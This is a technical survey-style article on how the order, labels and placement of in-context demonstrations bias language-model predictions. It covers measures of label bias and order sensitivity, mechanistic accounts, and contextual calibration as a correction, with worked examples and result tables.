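# Calibrating language models against demonstration bias and order effects: methods and limits

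## How demonstrations bias a model's answers

In-context learning means getting a language model to do a task from instructions and examples in its prompt, without changing the model's weights. To classify a film review as positive or negative, for example, a user writes a few reviews with their labels, adds the new review, and sees how the model continues the text. Each labeled example is called a demonstration. The technique became widely known with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and it is appealing because a user can create a new classifier just by writing a new prompt. However, the labels of the demonstrations, their order and the words that name the classes also affect the prediction, and they often shift it in the same direction for every input. Post-hoc calibration methods correct for this label bias by adjusting the probabilities after the model has computed them, without changing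 the weights.

Much of this work starts from a diagnosis of GPT-3 by Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*. Their introductory example is a prompt with two demonstrations:

```
Input: Subpar acting.   Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film.  Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing.         Sentiment:
```

The third line holds the input to classify. A language model turns this text into a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, about 50,000 of them for GPT-3. Only the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" matter here, and the user rescales them to sum to one to get the label probabilities. If the model gives 0.30 to "Positive" and 0.10 to "Negative", the label probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The logarithm of their ratio, called the log-odds, is ln 3, or about 1.1. Log-odds are convenient because their sign gives the two-class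 prediction, which is Positive above zero and Negative below it.

These numbers can be misleading because a label word can span several tokens. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) describes a tokenizer that splits "toxic" into "to" and "xic", so a program that matched only the first token counted correct answers as unreadable.

### Three biases in GPT-3

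Zhao and colleagues drew ten random sets of four demonstrations from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, and ran the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on every ordering of each set. Reordering four demonstrations could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely above chance, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. With only two demonstrations, accuracy was 88.5% when a complaint about a Disney sequel came before praise for an independent film, and 51.3% when the order was reversed.

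Longer prompts and larger models did not reliably reduce the variation in results across prompts. It stayed large with sixteen demonstrations and could stay large in the 175-billion-parameter model. On DBPedia, a topic dataset with fourteen classes, adding one demonstration to a prompt that had none lowered mean accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. These measurements come from an old model, but *Order Matters* (2025) found in its experiments that order affects newer models, including GPT-5-nano, about as much as the choice of examples does.

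To find out what drove the swings, Zhao and colleagues tested all sixteen sequences of four Positive and Negative labels, from P P P P to N N N N, and counted how often the model answered Positive on a validation set with equal numbers of each class. The model heavily over-predicted whichever label had more demonstrations, a tendency called majority label bias. This bias also explains the odd drop on DBPedia, where a model given one demonstration often repeated its class. The bias also appeared outside classification, on LAMA, which tests factual recall with prompts such as "Obama was born in". There, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, when only 24.7% should have.

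Even after a balanced prompt, P P N N, the model leaned strongly towards Negative. After P P P N, it answered Negative for nearly 90% of the inputs, although three of the four demonstrations were Positive. Zhao and colleagues called this recency bias, meaning that labels near the end of the prompt influence the answer more than earlier ones. The LAMA results show roughly how the effect varied by position. The model overused the answers of the first and second demonstrations by 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points, and those of the third and fourth by 14.3 and 16.1.

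Common-token bias, the third bias that Zhao and colleagues list, can occur without demonstrations. DBPedia has equal numbers of items in each class, yet GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between how often each label name occurs on the web and how often the model chose it, so frequency accounts for less than half of the variance.

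Later evidence supports the part about label words but undercuts the part about frequency. Guo and Yuan tested five models with eight or nine billion parameters. Two were ordinary left-to-right models (Llama-3 and Qwen3.5), and three were diffusion models, which fill in masked positions over several steps. They used the same film reviews throughout and changed only the label words. With "strong" and "weak" as labels, all five models worked. With "kind" and "cruel", at eight demonstrations in alternating order, four of the five answered "kind" for at least 99% of the inputs. Word frequency predicted the direction of the bias poorly. In 14 cases where one word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the bias favored the more common word in only 7. The model's preference before it had seen any demonstrations was a better predictor, giving the right direction in 33 of 45 cases. The bias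 therefore comes from the model and has to be measured there, rather than estimated from word frequencies.

Guo and Yuan also found behaviour that contradicts majority and recency bias. In a strictly alternating prompt that begins with "true", an odd number of demonstrations gives "true" one extra example and the last position, so both biases predict more answers of "true". Llama-3 instead answered "true" for 28% to 44% of inputs at odd counts, compared with 79% to 91% at even counts of ten or more. The 2021 biases are tendencies that a newer model can reverse.

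### The shift in the output

Zhao and colleagues also observed that the biases typically result in a simple shift of the output distribution, which makes correction plausible. They plotted the probability of Positive for 25 test inputs under one sentiment prompt. Positive reviews mostly scored higher than negative ones, but the probabilities were too high overall, so the usual threshold of 0.5 produced many false positives. That threshold gave 67% accuracy, while a threshold of 0.68 gave 94% accuracy on the validation set.

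In log-odds, a probability of 0.68 is ln(0.68/0.32), about 0.75. Moving the threshold is therefore the same as subtracting 0.75 from the log-odds of every input and keeping the cut at zero:

corrected log-odds(x) = log-odds(x) − b

Here b is the bias of this prompt, which does not depend on the input x. Subtracting it therefore does not change the ranking of the inputs from most to least positive. Every correction of this type assumes that the ranking is sound but the zero point is off, and the methods differ largely in how they estimate b. Contextual calibration, Zhao and colleagues' method, estimates b from the model's answer to a dummy input such as "N/A".

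Zhao and colleagues used labelled validation data to find the 0.68 threshold behind the 94% figure. The result shows that a good threshold existed for that prompt, but it is little evidence that one can be found without labels. The premise that a constant shift can correct the answers can also be false. Suppose a prompt gives a glowing review log-odds of 2.0 for Positive and a scathing one 0.5. The model labels both Positive, and subtracting 1 from each repairs the error. But suppose another order of the same demonstrations gives the glowing review 0.3 and the scathing one 0.9. Because the scathing review now scores higher, no constant can put it below zero while keeping the glowing one above.

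Guo and Yuan give partial evidence of how often the premise holds. Among 86 combinations of model and label pair, they counted 45 as collapsed, meaning that at least 80% of the answers were the same word and accuracy was near chance. Subtracting the average log-odds of the test inputs rebalanced the predictions in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. The restored accuracy is the real evidence for the shift, since centring scores on their own mean usually splits them about evenly whatever they contain. In the other nine cases, the scores carried no information about the input, so a better threshold could not have helped.

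In the older, statistical sense of "calibration", a classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures this with expected calibration error, which sorts the n predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size: ECE = Σ (|B_m|/n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|. Zhao and colleagues say in a footnote that they mean something different, and that they take the word from weighing scales, which need zeroing before use. Label bias and statistical calibration can each change without the other. Doubling every log-odds value leaves all predictions, and so any label bias, unchanged, but turns a confidence of 0.70 into 0.84.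 Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better statistical calibration either. When Zhang and colleagues gave LLaMA-30B one SST-2 demonstration instead of none, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 93.0%, but calibration error also rose, from 0.083 to 0.163.

### Why order can matter at all

GPT-style models are transformers, which compute a vector for each token at every layer. Attention updates each token's vector using a weighted average of other tokens' vectors. A softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so attention alone would treat the prompt as an unordered collection of tokens.

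Two additions, positional encodings and the causal mask, break the symmetry. Positional encodings mark each token's position. The causal mask restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it; in the notation of *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), the token at position i has access only to positions 1 to i. In the prompt above, the model's vectors for "Beautiful film" can therefore depend on "Subpar acting", but not the reverse. Swapping the two lines changes both sets of vectors. The last position, where the model makes its prediction, has access to the whole prompt, but the vectors it uses already depend on the order. The model can't do without order information altogether, because it also needs word order to match "Negative" to the right review.

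The theoretical analysis in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) suggests that the causal mask favours early positions, because later tokens draw on them repeatedly through the layers, while common positional encodings favour recent positions, because they weaken attention with distance. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds the residual connections that carry each token's vector forward from layer to layer. In this theory, the combined influence is often U-shaped, high at both ends of the prompt and low in the middle. These effects aren't specific to labels and don't yet explain why a model should repeat the last label.

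Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, looked for that explanation inside Llama-7B and GPT-J. They replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that the models could not rely on the labels' meaning, and searched for the attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) that mattered most for the answer. Disabling twelve heads, about 1% of the total, cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. They hypothesize that these heads compare the new input with each demonstration, through attention from the last position to the label positions, and then copy the labels in proportion to the match. This would explain majority label bias, because a label that occurs more often receives attention at more positions, which increases its total. When they deleted one "foo" demonstration, attention to "foo" fell and attention to "bar" rose.

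One proposed explanation for recency bias is that positional encoding adds a term to the attention score that gives later labels more weight. A toy calculation shows how small this effect could be and still produce the P P P N result. If all four demonstrations match the input equally well, and each label gets r times the attention of the one before it, the three Positives get a total of 1 + r + r² and the Negative gets r³. The model then answers Negative when r exceeds about 1.84. For P P N N, any r above 1 is enough.

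Yu and Ananiadou tested the idea by removing the positional term from the twelve heads. As predicted, attention to near labels fell and attention to far ones rose. The spread of accuracy across demonstration orders shrank by 23.4% in Llama and 10.6% in GPT-J, or 17% on average. A similar change, amplifying the signal from the less common label, reduced majority bias by 22%. The mechanism seems real but incomplete, because most of the order effect remained after the positional term was removed. Yu and Ananiadou attribute part of the remainder to earlier layers, where position already affects what each token's vector contains.

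Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced the same kind of foo/bar task through three newer models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They found roughly the lookup that Yu and Ananiadou had described, spread over about ninety heads in Qwen3-4B. They also found about two dozen heads, which they call brakes, that write against whichever label came last. Disabling the brakes tilts the model's answers towards that label. Recency bias in such a model therefore depends on the balance between a pull towards the last label and a push away from it, which need not cancel out. If the push were too strong, it would produce the reversed pattern that Guo and Yuan saw in Llama-3, though neither pair tested that connection.

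Gao and Gao also complicate the account of majority bias, which relies on a total that grows with every repetition. On longer prompts, they found that a head's total attention to matching labels was roughly fixed, so additional matching demonstrations divided the same amount of attention among themselves. However, their main prompts had equal numbers of each class, so they did not test the unbalanced case directly.

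Pham, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*, took five demonstrations and one query, built all 120 orderings of the demonstrations, and recorded the final-layer vector at the last token for each. The model converts this vector into its next-word probabilities. The vectors formed clusters. Orderings with the same first demonstration lay close together, and orderings with the same last demonstration did too, though less strongly. Prompts in different clusters are likely to get different predictions, which links order sensitivity to how these vectors cluster.

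This finding is compatible with recency bias, where the last demonstration influences the answer most, because Pham and colleagues measured how similar the answers were to each other. Two prompts that share a first demonstration may well get similar answers without those answers leaning towards that demonstration's label.

They attribute the first-demonstration effect to the causal mask, which prevents later tokens from altering the first token's vector. Under idealised conditions, all the other vectors converge to that vector exponentially fast with depth, so two prompts with the same first token end up at the same point. Taken literally, the theorem implies too much, because every ordering of the sentiment prompt above begins with the word "Input" and so all of them would be equivalent at infinite depth. Herasimchyk and colleagues find that this collapse is no longer inevitable once the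 analysis includes residual connections.

The experiments provide better support. Pham and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch with and without each component and measured how strongly each part of a prompt affected the final vector. The opening tokens had markedly higher influence only in models with a causal mask. Without a mask, the influence of the closing tokens remained high under sinusoidal positional encoding, but not under rotary or trainable encoding. They leave the mechanism behind the last-demonstration effect open.

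## Measuring label bias and order sensitivity

A model can lean towards one label whatever the order of its demonstrations, or it can give balanced predictions that change from one order to the next. Accuracy can hide both problems. A better test takes labeled inputs with equal numbers of each class, runs them all under several orders of the same demonstrations, and keeps every individual prediction. Here are invented results for eight film reviews under three orders:

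| Review | True label | Order A | Order B | Order C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| 2 | Positive | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| 3 | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| 4 | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| 5 | Negative | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| 6 | Negative | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| 7 | Negative | Negative | Negative | Positive |
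| 8 | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |

### Four measurements

Let n be the number of inputs (8 here), K the number of orders (3), yᵢ the true label of input i, and ŷᵢₖ the model's prediction for it under order k. The predicted label distribution is the share of inputs that get each label c:

qₖ(c) = (number of inputs with ŷᵢₖ = c) / n

The model predicts Positive for 4/8 reviews under orders A and B and for 6/8 under order C. Half of the reviews are positive, so order C over-predicts Positive by 25 percentage points. A share of 6/8 would be right if six of the eight reviews were positive.

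Accuracy is aₖ = (number of inputs with ŷᵢₖ = yᵢ) / n, and its spread is the standard deviation over orders, where ā is the mean accuracy:

spread = √( (1/K) Σₖ (aₖ − ā)² )

All three orders get 6/8 right, so the spread is zero. The flip rate and worst-case accuracy look at each input across all the orders:

flip rate = (number of inputs whose K predictions are not all the same) / n

worst-case accuracy = (number of inputs with ŷᵢₖ = yᵢ for every k) / n

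Reviews 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 change their label at least once, so the flip rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. Only reviews 3, 4 and 8 are right every time, so worst-case accuracy is 3/8, or 37.5%, which is half the 75% accuracy of the worst single order. Each order makes the same number of mistakes but on different reviews, so the prompt would look perfectly stable to someone who checked only accuracy.

Two flip rates are comparable only if they come from the same number of orders, because adding an order can raise the number of flips found but never lower it. Orders A and B disagree on four reviews, and adding order C raises the count to five. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested six orders per question and found that three would have caught most of the flips, but not all.

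The flip rate also depends on how difficult the data is. An input can flip only if the model gets it wrong under at least one order, so the flip rate can't exceed the sum of the error rates. With three orders at 98% accuracy, at most 6% of inputs can flip, so a low flip rate on such an easy dataset is weak evidence of stability. A model that is guessing will flip often. A model tested in *Maya a1* (2026) changed its answer with the order of the options on 19.7% of English questions, but on 36.4% of questions in other languages, where it was close to guessing. Comparisons between models should therefore use identical inputs.

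### Bias in probabilities and in outcomes

Label counts ignore how much probability the model gave to each label. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, propose one measure based on probabilities and another based on outcomes. For the first, BiasScore, they average the label probabilities over held-out labeled inputs, separately for each true class, and then average the class results to get p̄(c). Averaging by class first prevents an unbalanced sample from looking like a biased model. BiasScore is the distance between p̄ and an even split over the |Y| labels:

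BiasScore = ½ Σ_c | p̄(c) − 1/|Y| |

The outcome measure is the relative standard deviation of class-wise accuracy, or RSD. It compares the accuracy on each class, acc_c, with the overall accuracy, acc:

RSD = √( (1/|Y|) Σ_c (acc_c − acc)² ) / acc

In the invented table, the model classifies three of four reviews correctly in each class with order A, so the RSD is 0. With order C, it classifies all four positive reviews correctly but only two of the four negative ones. The class accuracies of 1.0 and 0.5 are each 0.25 away from the overall accuracy of 0.75, so the RSD is 0.25/0.75, or 0.33.

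Each measure can miss a bias that the other detects. Suppose a model gives Positive a probability of 0.55 for every review. It never answers Negative, yet BiasScore is only 0.05, while RSD is 1.0, its maximum for two classes on balanced data. If the model instead gives Positive 0.99 for every positive review and 0.40 for every negative one, all its predictions are right and RSD is 0, but the average probability of Positive is 0.695, so BiasScore is 0.195. Reif and Schwartz argue that this hidden bias could cause errors on harder inputs, and they recommend reporting both measures.

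BiasScore also depends on confidence. Doubling the log-odds in the 0.55 example raises the probability to 0.60 and BiasScore to 0.10 without changing any predictions. BiasScore can therefore rise without the model's decisions becoming more lopsided.

Reif and Schwartz applied the measures to 279 tasks and ten models from the Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon families, with 7 to 40 billion parameters. With two demonstrations or none, RSD was 0.6 or more, and around 0.9 for models without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). Eight demonstrations lowered RSD to about 0.4, and adding more barely reduced it further. Instruction tuning also lowered RSD but often raised BiasScore, which may partly reflect sharper probabilities.

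They also found much less majority label bias than Zhao and colleagues had seen in GPT-3. On 197 two-class tasks with eight demonstrations, bias hardly increased until at least seven demonstrations had the same label.

RSD was better than BiasScore at identifying which demonstrations worked. For each task, Reif and Schwartz gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 five sets of demonstrations. Choosing the set with the lowest RSD gave an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false positives and misses) of 0.553, close to the 0.565 of the best set. Choosing by lowest BiasScore gave 0.457, slightly below the average across sets. Part of RSD's advantage comes from its formula, which divides by accuracy.

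Neither measure detects flips, since both describe one prompt at a time. Pooling results over orders doesn't solve this either. Hanna and Feng (2026) found this with multiple-choice questions in *A, B, C, or Stable?*. They rotated the answer options and measured how much the model's success depended on the position of the right answer. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, it almost stopped favoring particular positions overall. The standard deviation across positions fell from 5.56 to 0.81 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 6.5 points. Yet the answer still changed under rotation for 53.3% of the questions, compared with 54.7% without reasoning first.

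GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate fell by 7.6 points from 20.3% when it wrote an answer before seeing the options and then matched that answer to one of them, but its accuracy didn't change significantly.

### Separating order from noise

A model may change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. One cause is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next token. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most probable token, but hosted models are still not fully repeatable. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. They differed because the way the server groups requests into batches slightly changes the arithmetic. With software that removes this effect, all 1,000 completions were identical.

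These differences have fewer chances to appear in short answers such as class labels. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the variation is negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Label predictions near the decision threshold are therefore vulnerable to this variation, and they are also the predictions that reordering is most likely to flip.

The remedy is to measure the noise directly. Paruchuri and colleagues ran each question under six orders and also ran one fixed order six times, then subtracted one flip rate from the other:

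order excess = flip rate over K orders − flip rate over K repeats of one order

Reordering the evidence passages for medical questions changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer on 20% of questions at temperature 0. Repeating the same prompt changed it on 11%, so the order excess was 9 points. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 21% and 15%. More than half of the apparent order sensitivity in these two tests could therefore be noise. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the order excess was a larger share of the total, about 51% to 75%. The subtraction gives an estimate, and Paruchuri and colleagues warn that it does not identify which individual flips were due to order. The estimate can be negative when noise dominates.

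### Ten models on one sentiment task

*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on demonstrations in recent models. The study tested ten models from seven providers on 200 film-review sentences from SST-5, which has five classes from very negative to very positive. Each prompt had 25 demonstrations, five per class, and asked for a number from 1 to 5.

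The researchers varied three things separately. To test label order, they reversed the numbering so that 1 meant very positive instead of very negative, changed the demonstrations' labels to match, and converted the answers back before comparing them. To test demonstration order, they used a base order, a random order, and two orders sorted by class, one ascending and one descending. To test placement, they put the demonstrations before the new sentence, after it, or half on each side.

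The first three columns of results below are flip rates at temperature 0. The last two are flip rates at temperature 0.7, one comparing two runs of the same prompt and the other comparing one run with each label order. All values are percentages.

| Model | Demonstration order | Label order | Placement | Same prompt twice, 0.7 | Label order, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0 | 14.0 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 13.0 |
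| Qwen3.7-Plus | 12.0 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0 | 10.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0 | 8.5 | 32.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.0 | 18.0 | 22.5 | 5.0 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.5 | 19.5 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 29.0 | 9.5 | 19.0 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30.0 | 16.5 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.5 | 18.0 | 34.0 | 16.0 | 21.0 |
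| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.0 | 19.5 | 39.4 | 6.0 | 18.5 |

Across all three tests, flip rates ran from 8.5% to 61.5%. Reordering the same 25 examples changed the answer for a share of sentences that ranged from 10.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 14.9%) to 33.0% for Llama 4 Maverick (26.9% to 39.8%). Flip rates count every change equally, so these figures may include small changes, such as from negative to very negative.

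The columns aren't directly comparable because the label-order test has two arrangements, the placement test has three, and the demonstration-order test has four. This may partly explain the models' lower flip rates for label order.

The 61.5% also needs qualification, because putting the demonstrations after the new sentence changes the format of the task as well as its order. The new sentence's unanswered "Label:" line then sits above the demonstrations, and the prompt ends with a completed example, so the model has to go back and fill in a blank. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 26 points of accuracy in that arrangement.

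Wang and colleagues conclude that every model is sensitive to all three changes, because all thirty confidence intervals exclude zero. This is a very weak test. They use Wilson intervals, which exclude zero if the answer to even one of the 200 sentences flips. To show an effect of order, a flip rate has to exceed the noise rate.

They made that comparison for label order at temperature 0.7, using McNemar's test, which considers only the sentences that flipped in one comparison but not the other. For six of the ten models, significantly more of these sentences flipped after the reversal than after a simple repeat. The exceptions were Qwen3.7-Plus, Grok 4.3 and both DeepSeek models. These four also generated the most hidden reasoning before their one-character answers, between 156 and 512 tokens on average, which may have added noise.

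The label-order effect remains unproven for these four models. Wang and colleagues argue that order still affects them, because the models had also flipped at temperature 0, where they say any change must come from the prompt. But they didn't measure the noise at temperature 0, and the Gemini repeats show that it can be substantial.

The demonstration-order test had no repeated runs, but the noise column allows a rough check. If two runs of a prompt disagree on 5% of inputs, four runs will show a flip on at most 15% on average, because each of the last three runs differs from the first on 5%. Three times the noise rate is therefore a ceiling on the flips that noise alone should produce in the demonstration-order column. Six models exceed it: both Claude models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Llama's 33.0% is well above its ceiling of 18.0%, but GPT-5.4's 18.0%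 is only just above its ceiling of 15.0%, and sampling error could explain the gap. The other four models fall below their ceilings but may still have a real order effect, since there should be less noise at temperature 0 than at 0.7.

Wang and colleagues accessed the models in the table through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, on 16 and 17 June 2026, so the figures don't cover later releases. In May 2026, Paruchuri and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.5, which are newer than the Anthropic and OpenAI models in the table. Under six option orders, Claude Opus 4.7 changed its answers on 13% of questions and ChatGPT 5.5 on 9%. But results for option order don't necessarily apply to demonstrations.

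### Where accuracy and stability part ways

To see what affects stability, Wang and colleagues changed one feature of the prompt or model at a time. Their baseline was Qwen3-8B Instruct with numeric labels and five demonstrations per class, and they averaged results over up to five datasets and three random draws of demonstrations. Each flip rate here compares only two arrangements. The baseline had 55.6% accuracy, a label-order flip rate of 12.7%, and demonstration-order flip rates of 30.8% (random against ascending) and 26.1% (random against descending). The table shows selected changes in percentage points.

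| Change | Accuracy | Label-order flips | Flips, random vs ascending | Flips, random vs descending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels such as "Option_3" | +6.5 | +0.5 | −7.3 | −7.3 |
| Words as labels | +1.3 | +59.5 | −13.2 | −2.0 |
| No description of the labels | −3.7 | +48.8 | −11.9 | +8.4 |
| One demonstration per class | +4.4 | +3.4 | −16.8 | −7.3 |
| Instruction as a question | −3.6 | +4.0 | +0.7 | +20.5 |
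| Reasoning version of the model | +3.0 | +9.4 | −8.8 | −2.1 |
| Three classes instead of five | +25.0 | −16.3 | −32.4 | −26.4 |
| Two classes instead of five | +43.9 | −17.3 | −47.4 | −35.6 |

The reasoning version is more accurate and less sensitive to demonstration order, but more sensitive to label order. A user who picked the model on accuracy alone would miss this tradeoff. Phrasing the instruction as a question lowers accuracy by only 3.6 points but raises one of the demonstration-order flip rates by 20.5 points. That increase is an average and varies widely, with a standard deviation of 16.1 points.

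The two largest increases may come more from the test than from order. Without a description of the labels, only the demonstrations show that 1 now means very positive, so a model that keeps to the usual reading of the scale will appear to flip. With words as labels, it isn't clear what reversing the scale should mean, because "very negative" has its own meaning. If a model gives the same word in both runs and the scoring then reverses one of them, every answer except the middle class counts as a flip. With classes of equal size, that means 100% on the two binary datasets, 67% on the three-class one and 80% on each of the two five-class ones, or about 85% on average. Wang and colleagues also tested four models with word labels and no description, and the label-order flip rates were all between 82% and 84%, which suggests that the models were following the meaning of the words.

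Reducing the number of classes was the only change that consistently improved accuracy and every flip rate. Some of this improvement is automatic, because merging negative with very negative removes any flips between them. The two-class version also drops the neutral sentences, which are probably among the hardest. Using fewer classes is still practical when a user doesn't need the finer scale. Wang and colleagues also tried two calibration methods, but neither reduced label-order flips.

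### Order compared with the choice of examples

Users often put more effort into choosing demonstrations than into ordering them. *Order Matters* compares the two with a grid of ten demonstration sets and ten permutations. Each permutation starts from the same kind of default arrangement, sorted by label and then alphabetically, so that "the same order" has a meaning for different examples. If aᵢⱼ is the accuracy of set i under permutation j on 500 test inputs, the two sensitivities are:

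order sensitivity = average over sets i of the standard deviation of aᵢ₁, …, aᵢ,₁₀

selection sensitivity = average over permutations j of the standard deviation of a₁ⱼ, …, a₁₀,ⱼ

Averaged over all models and datasets, order sensitivity was 1.97 percentage points and selection sensitivity was 2.25, about 14% more. The gap was 9% in classification and 46% in tasks with free-form answers. It varied between models, with no clear trend by size. Selection sensitivity was 1.67 times order sensitivity for Gemma-3 27B, but 0.85 times for GPT-5-nano.

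These spreads are far smaller than the swings in GPT-3, but they measure accuracy and so miss prediction flips that cancel out. They also include some chance variation. If two orders are equally good in the long run but differ in correctness on 10% of inputs, their accuracies on 500 inputs will still vary with a standard deviation of about one point each. Chance also adds variation when the examples change, so it pulls the ratio of the two sensitivities towards 1. The comparison supports testing order as well as selection, but it can't establish that they matter equally.

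It is also possible to find a good order, but this requires labeled data. In classification, the order selected from 128 candidate permutations using a separate development set reached about 99% of the best order's accuracy. Around 250 development examples were enough. However, the best order for one set of maths problems did no better than a random order on another set, so the search must be repeated for each task.

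### Moving the whole block

The demonstrations can also stay in the same order while the whole block moves to another part of the prompt. Chat models usually receive a system prompt with general instructions, followed by the user's message. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, placed five demonstrations at the start or end of each, with the start of the user's message as the default. They report the change in accuracy relative to a prompt without demonstrations, and the share of answers that differ from the default:

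prediction change = (number of answers that differ from the default placement) / (number of queries)

The tests covered ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On news classification with the smallest, Qwen-1.5B, moving the block changed up to 45.5% of the predictions. For the largest swing in accuracy, the paper gives 20 points in one passage and 50 in another, so its averages are safer to use. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, they were:

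| Placement of demonstrations | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 33.6% |
| Start of system prompt | 68.9% |
| End of system prompt | 69.5% |
| Start of user's message | 68.7% |
| End of user's message, after the question | 45.2% |

Cobbina and Zhou found that placing demonstrations early worked best on average, but no placement was best for every model and task, so they advise users to test placement rather than rely on a default. On MMLU, the three placements before the question differ by less than one point, and none of the differences is significant. Only placement after the question is clearly worse, by 18 to 21 points in their paired comparisons. Part of that gap may come from answer format, because accuracy without demonstrations is 33.6%, surprisingly close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

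Larger models were generally more stable. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, moving the demonstrations from their default position to the start of the system prompt changed fewer than 10% of predictions for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, compared with over 20% for the 3-billion-parameter version. The best placement also varied by model. Qwen-1.5B did best on most tasks with the demonstrations in the system prompt, whereas the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 usually did best with them at the start of the user's message.

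## Correcting with a content-free input

A user with four labeled reviews can't find the right shift from a validation set. Contextual calibration gets it from the model instead. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that a text with nothing in it gives the model no grounds for choosing one label over another, so any preference it still shows must come from elsewhere, such as the demonstrations or the label words. They call such a dummy text a content-free input, and its label probabilities serve as the label prior. The procedure is short:

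1. Keep the whole prompt as it is, but put "N/A" in place of the input.
2. Record the label probabilities, then repeat with "[MASK]" and with an empty string.
3. Average the three sets of probabilities to get a prior p₀(c) for each label c.
4. For every real input x, divide the label probabilities by the prior and take the largest result:

prediction(x) = the label c with the largest p(c | x) / p₀(c)

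With the prompt that contains "Subpar acting" and "Beautiful film", GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of Positive. Suppose it gives a review a 58% probability of Positive with the same prompt. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives scores of 0.58/0.618, or 0.94, for Positive and 0.42/0.382, or 1.10, for Negative, so the prediction changes from Positive to Negative.

With two labels, this division subtracts a constant, b = ln(0.618/0.382), or 0.48, from the log-odds. The review's log-odds fall from 0.32 to −0.16. The threshold for Positive rises from 50% to 61.8%, so only reviews whose uncorrected probability of Positive lies between those values change label.

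With three or more labels, dividing by the prior can select a different label than subtracting it. Suppose the prior is 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the model gives an input probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. Division gives 1.17, 0.50 and 1.50, so the third label wins. Subtraction gives 0.10, −0.15 and 0.05, so the first label wins. Division favors labels with a small prior, because the same increase in probability is proportionally larger for them. Zhao and colleagues found that division worked better for classification. Subtraction worked better when the model could answer with any of its roughly 50,000 tokens, perhaps because many of those have priors close to zero.

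Changing the order, format or set of demonstrations changes the prior, so the user has to repeat the three dummy runs for each new prompt. One set of runs is enough for any number of inputs to the same prompt.

### Results on GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues fixed the prompt format for each dataset, drew five random sets of demonstrations and put each set in one arbitrary order. They did not balance the labels, so majority label bias could appear. The table shows the 175-billion-parameter model's mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the five sets in parentheses. The task in AGNews is to classify news by topic, in TREC to classify questions by the type of answer they need, and in CB and RTE to decide whether one text follows from another.

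| Dataset | 4 demonstrations, uncorrected | 4, corrected | 8 demonstrations, uncorrected | 8, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 61.0 (10.9) | 85.9 (1.3) | 79.1 (2.6) | 84.3 (2.5) |
| TREC | 60.2 (7.6) | 69.7 (1.4) | 45.6 (4.0) | 66.9 (6.5) |
| CB | 45.2 (19.4) | 60.7 (6.7) | 59.6 (11.3) | 65.0 (7.9) |
| DBPedia | 84.6 (5.8) | 86.9 (4.0) | 82.3 (7.8) | 86.9 (1.9) |
| RTE | 58.7 (11.9) | 60.4 (8.1) | 66.2 (5.8) | 65.5 (2.5) |
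| SST-2 | 93.6 (3.3) | 94.3 (1.0) | 95.6 (1.0) | 95.3 (0.7) |
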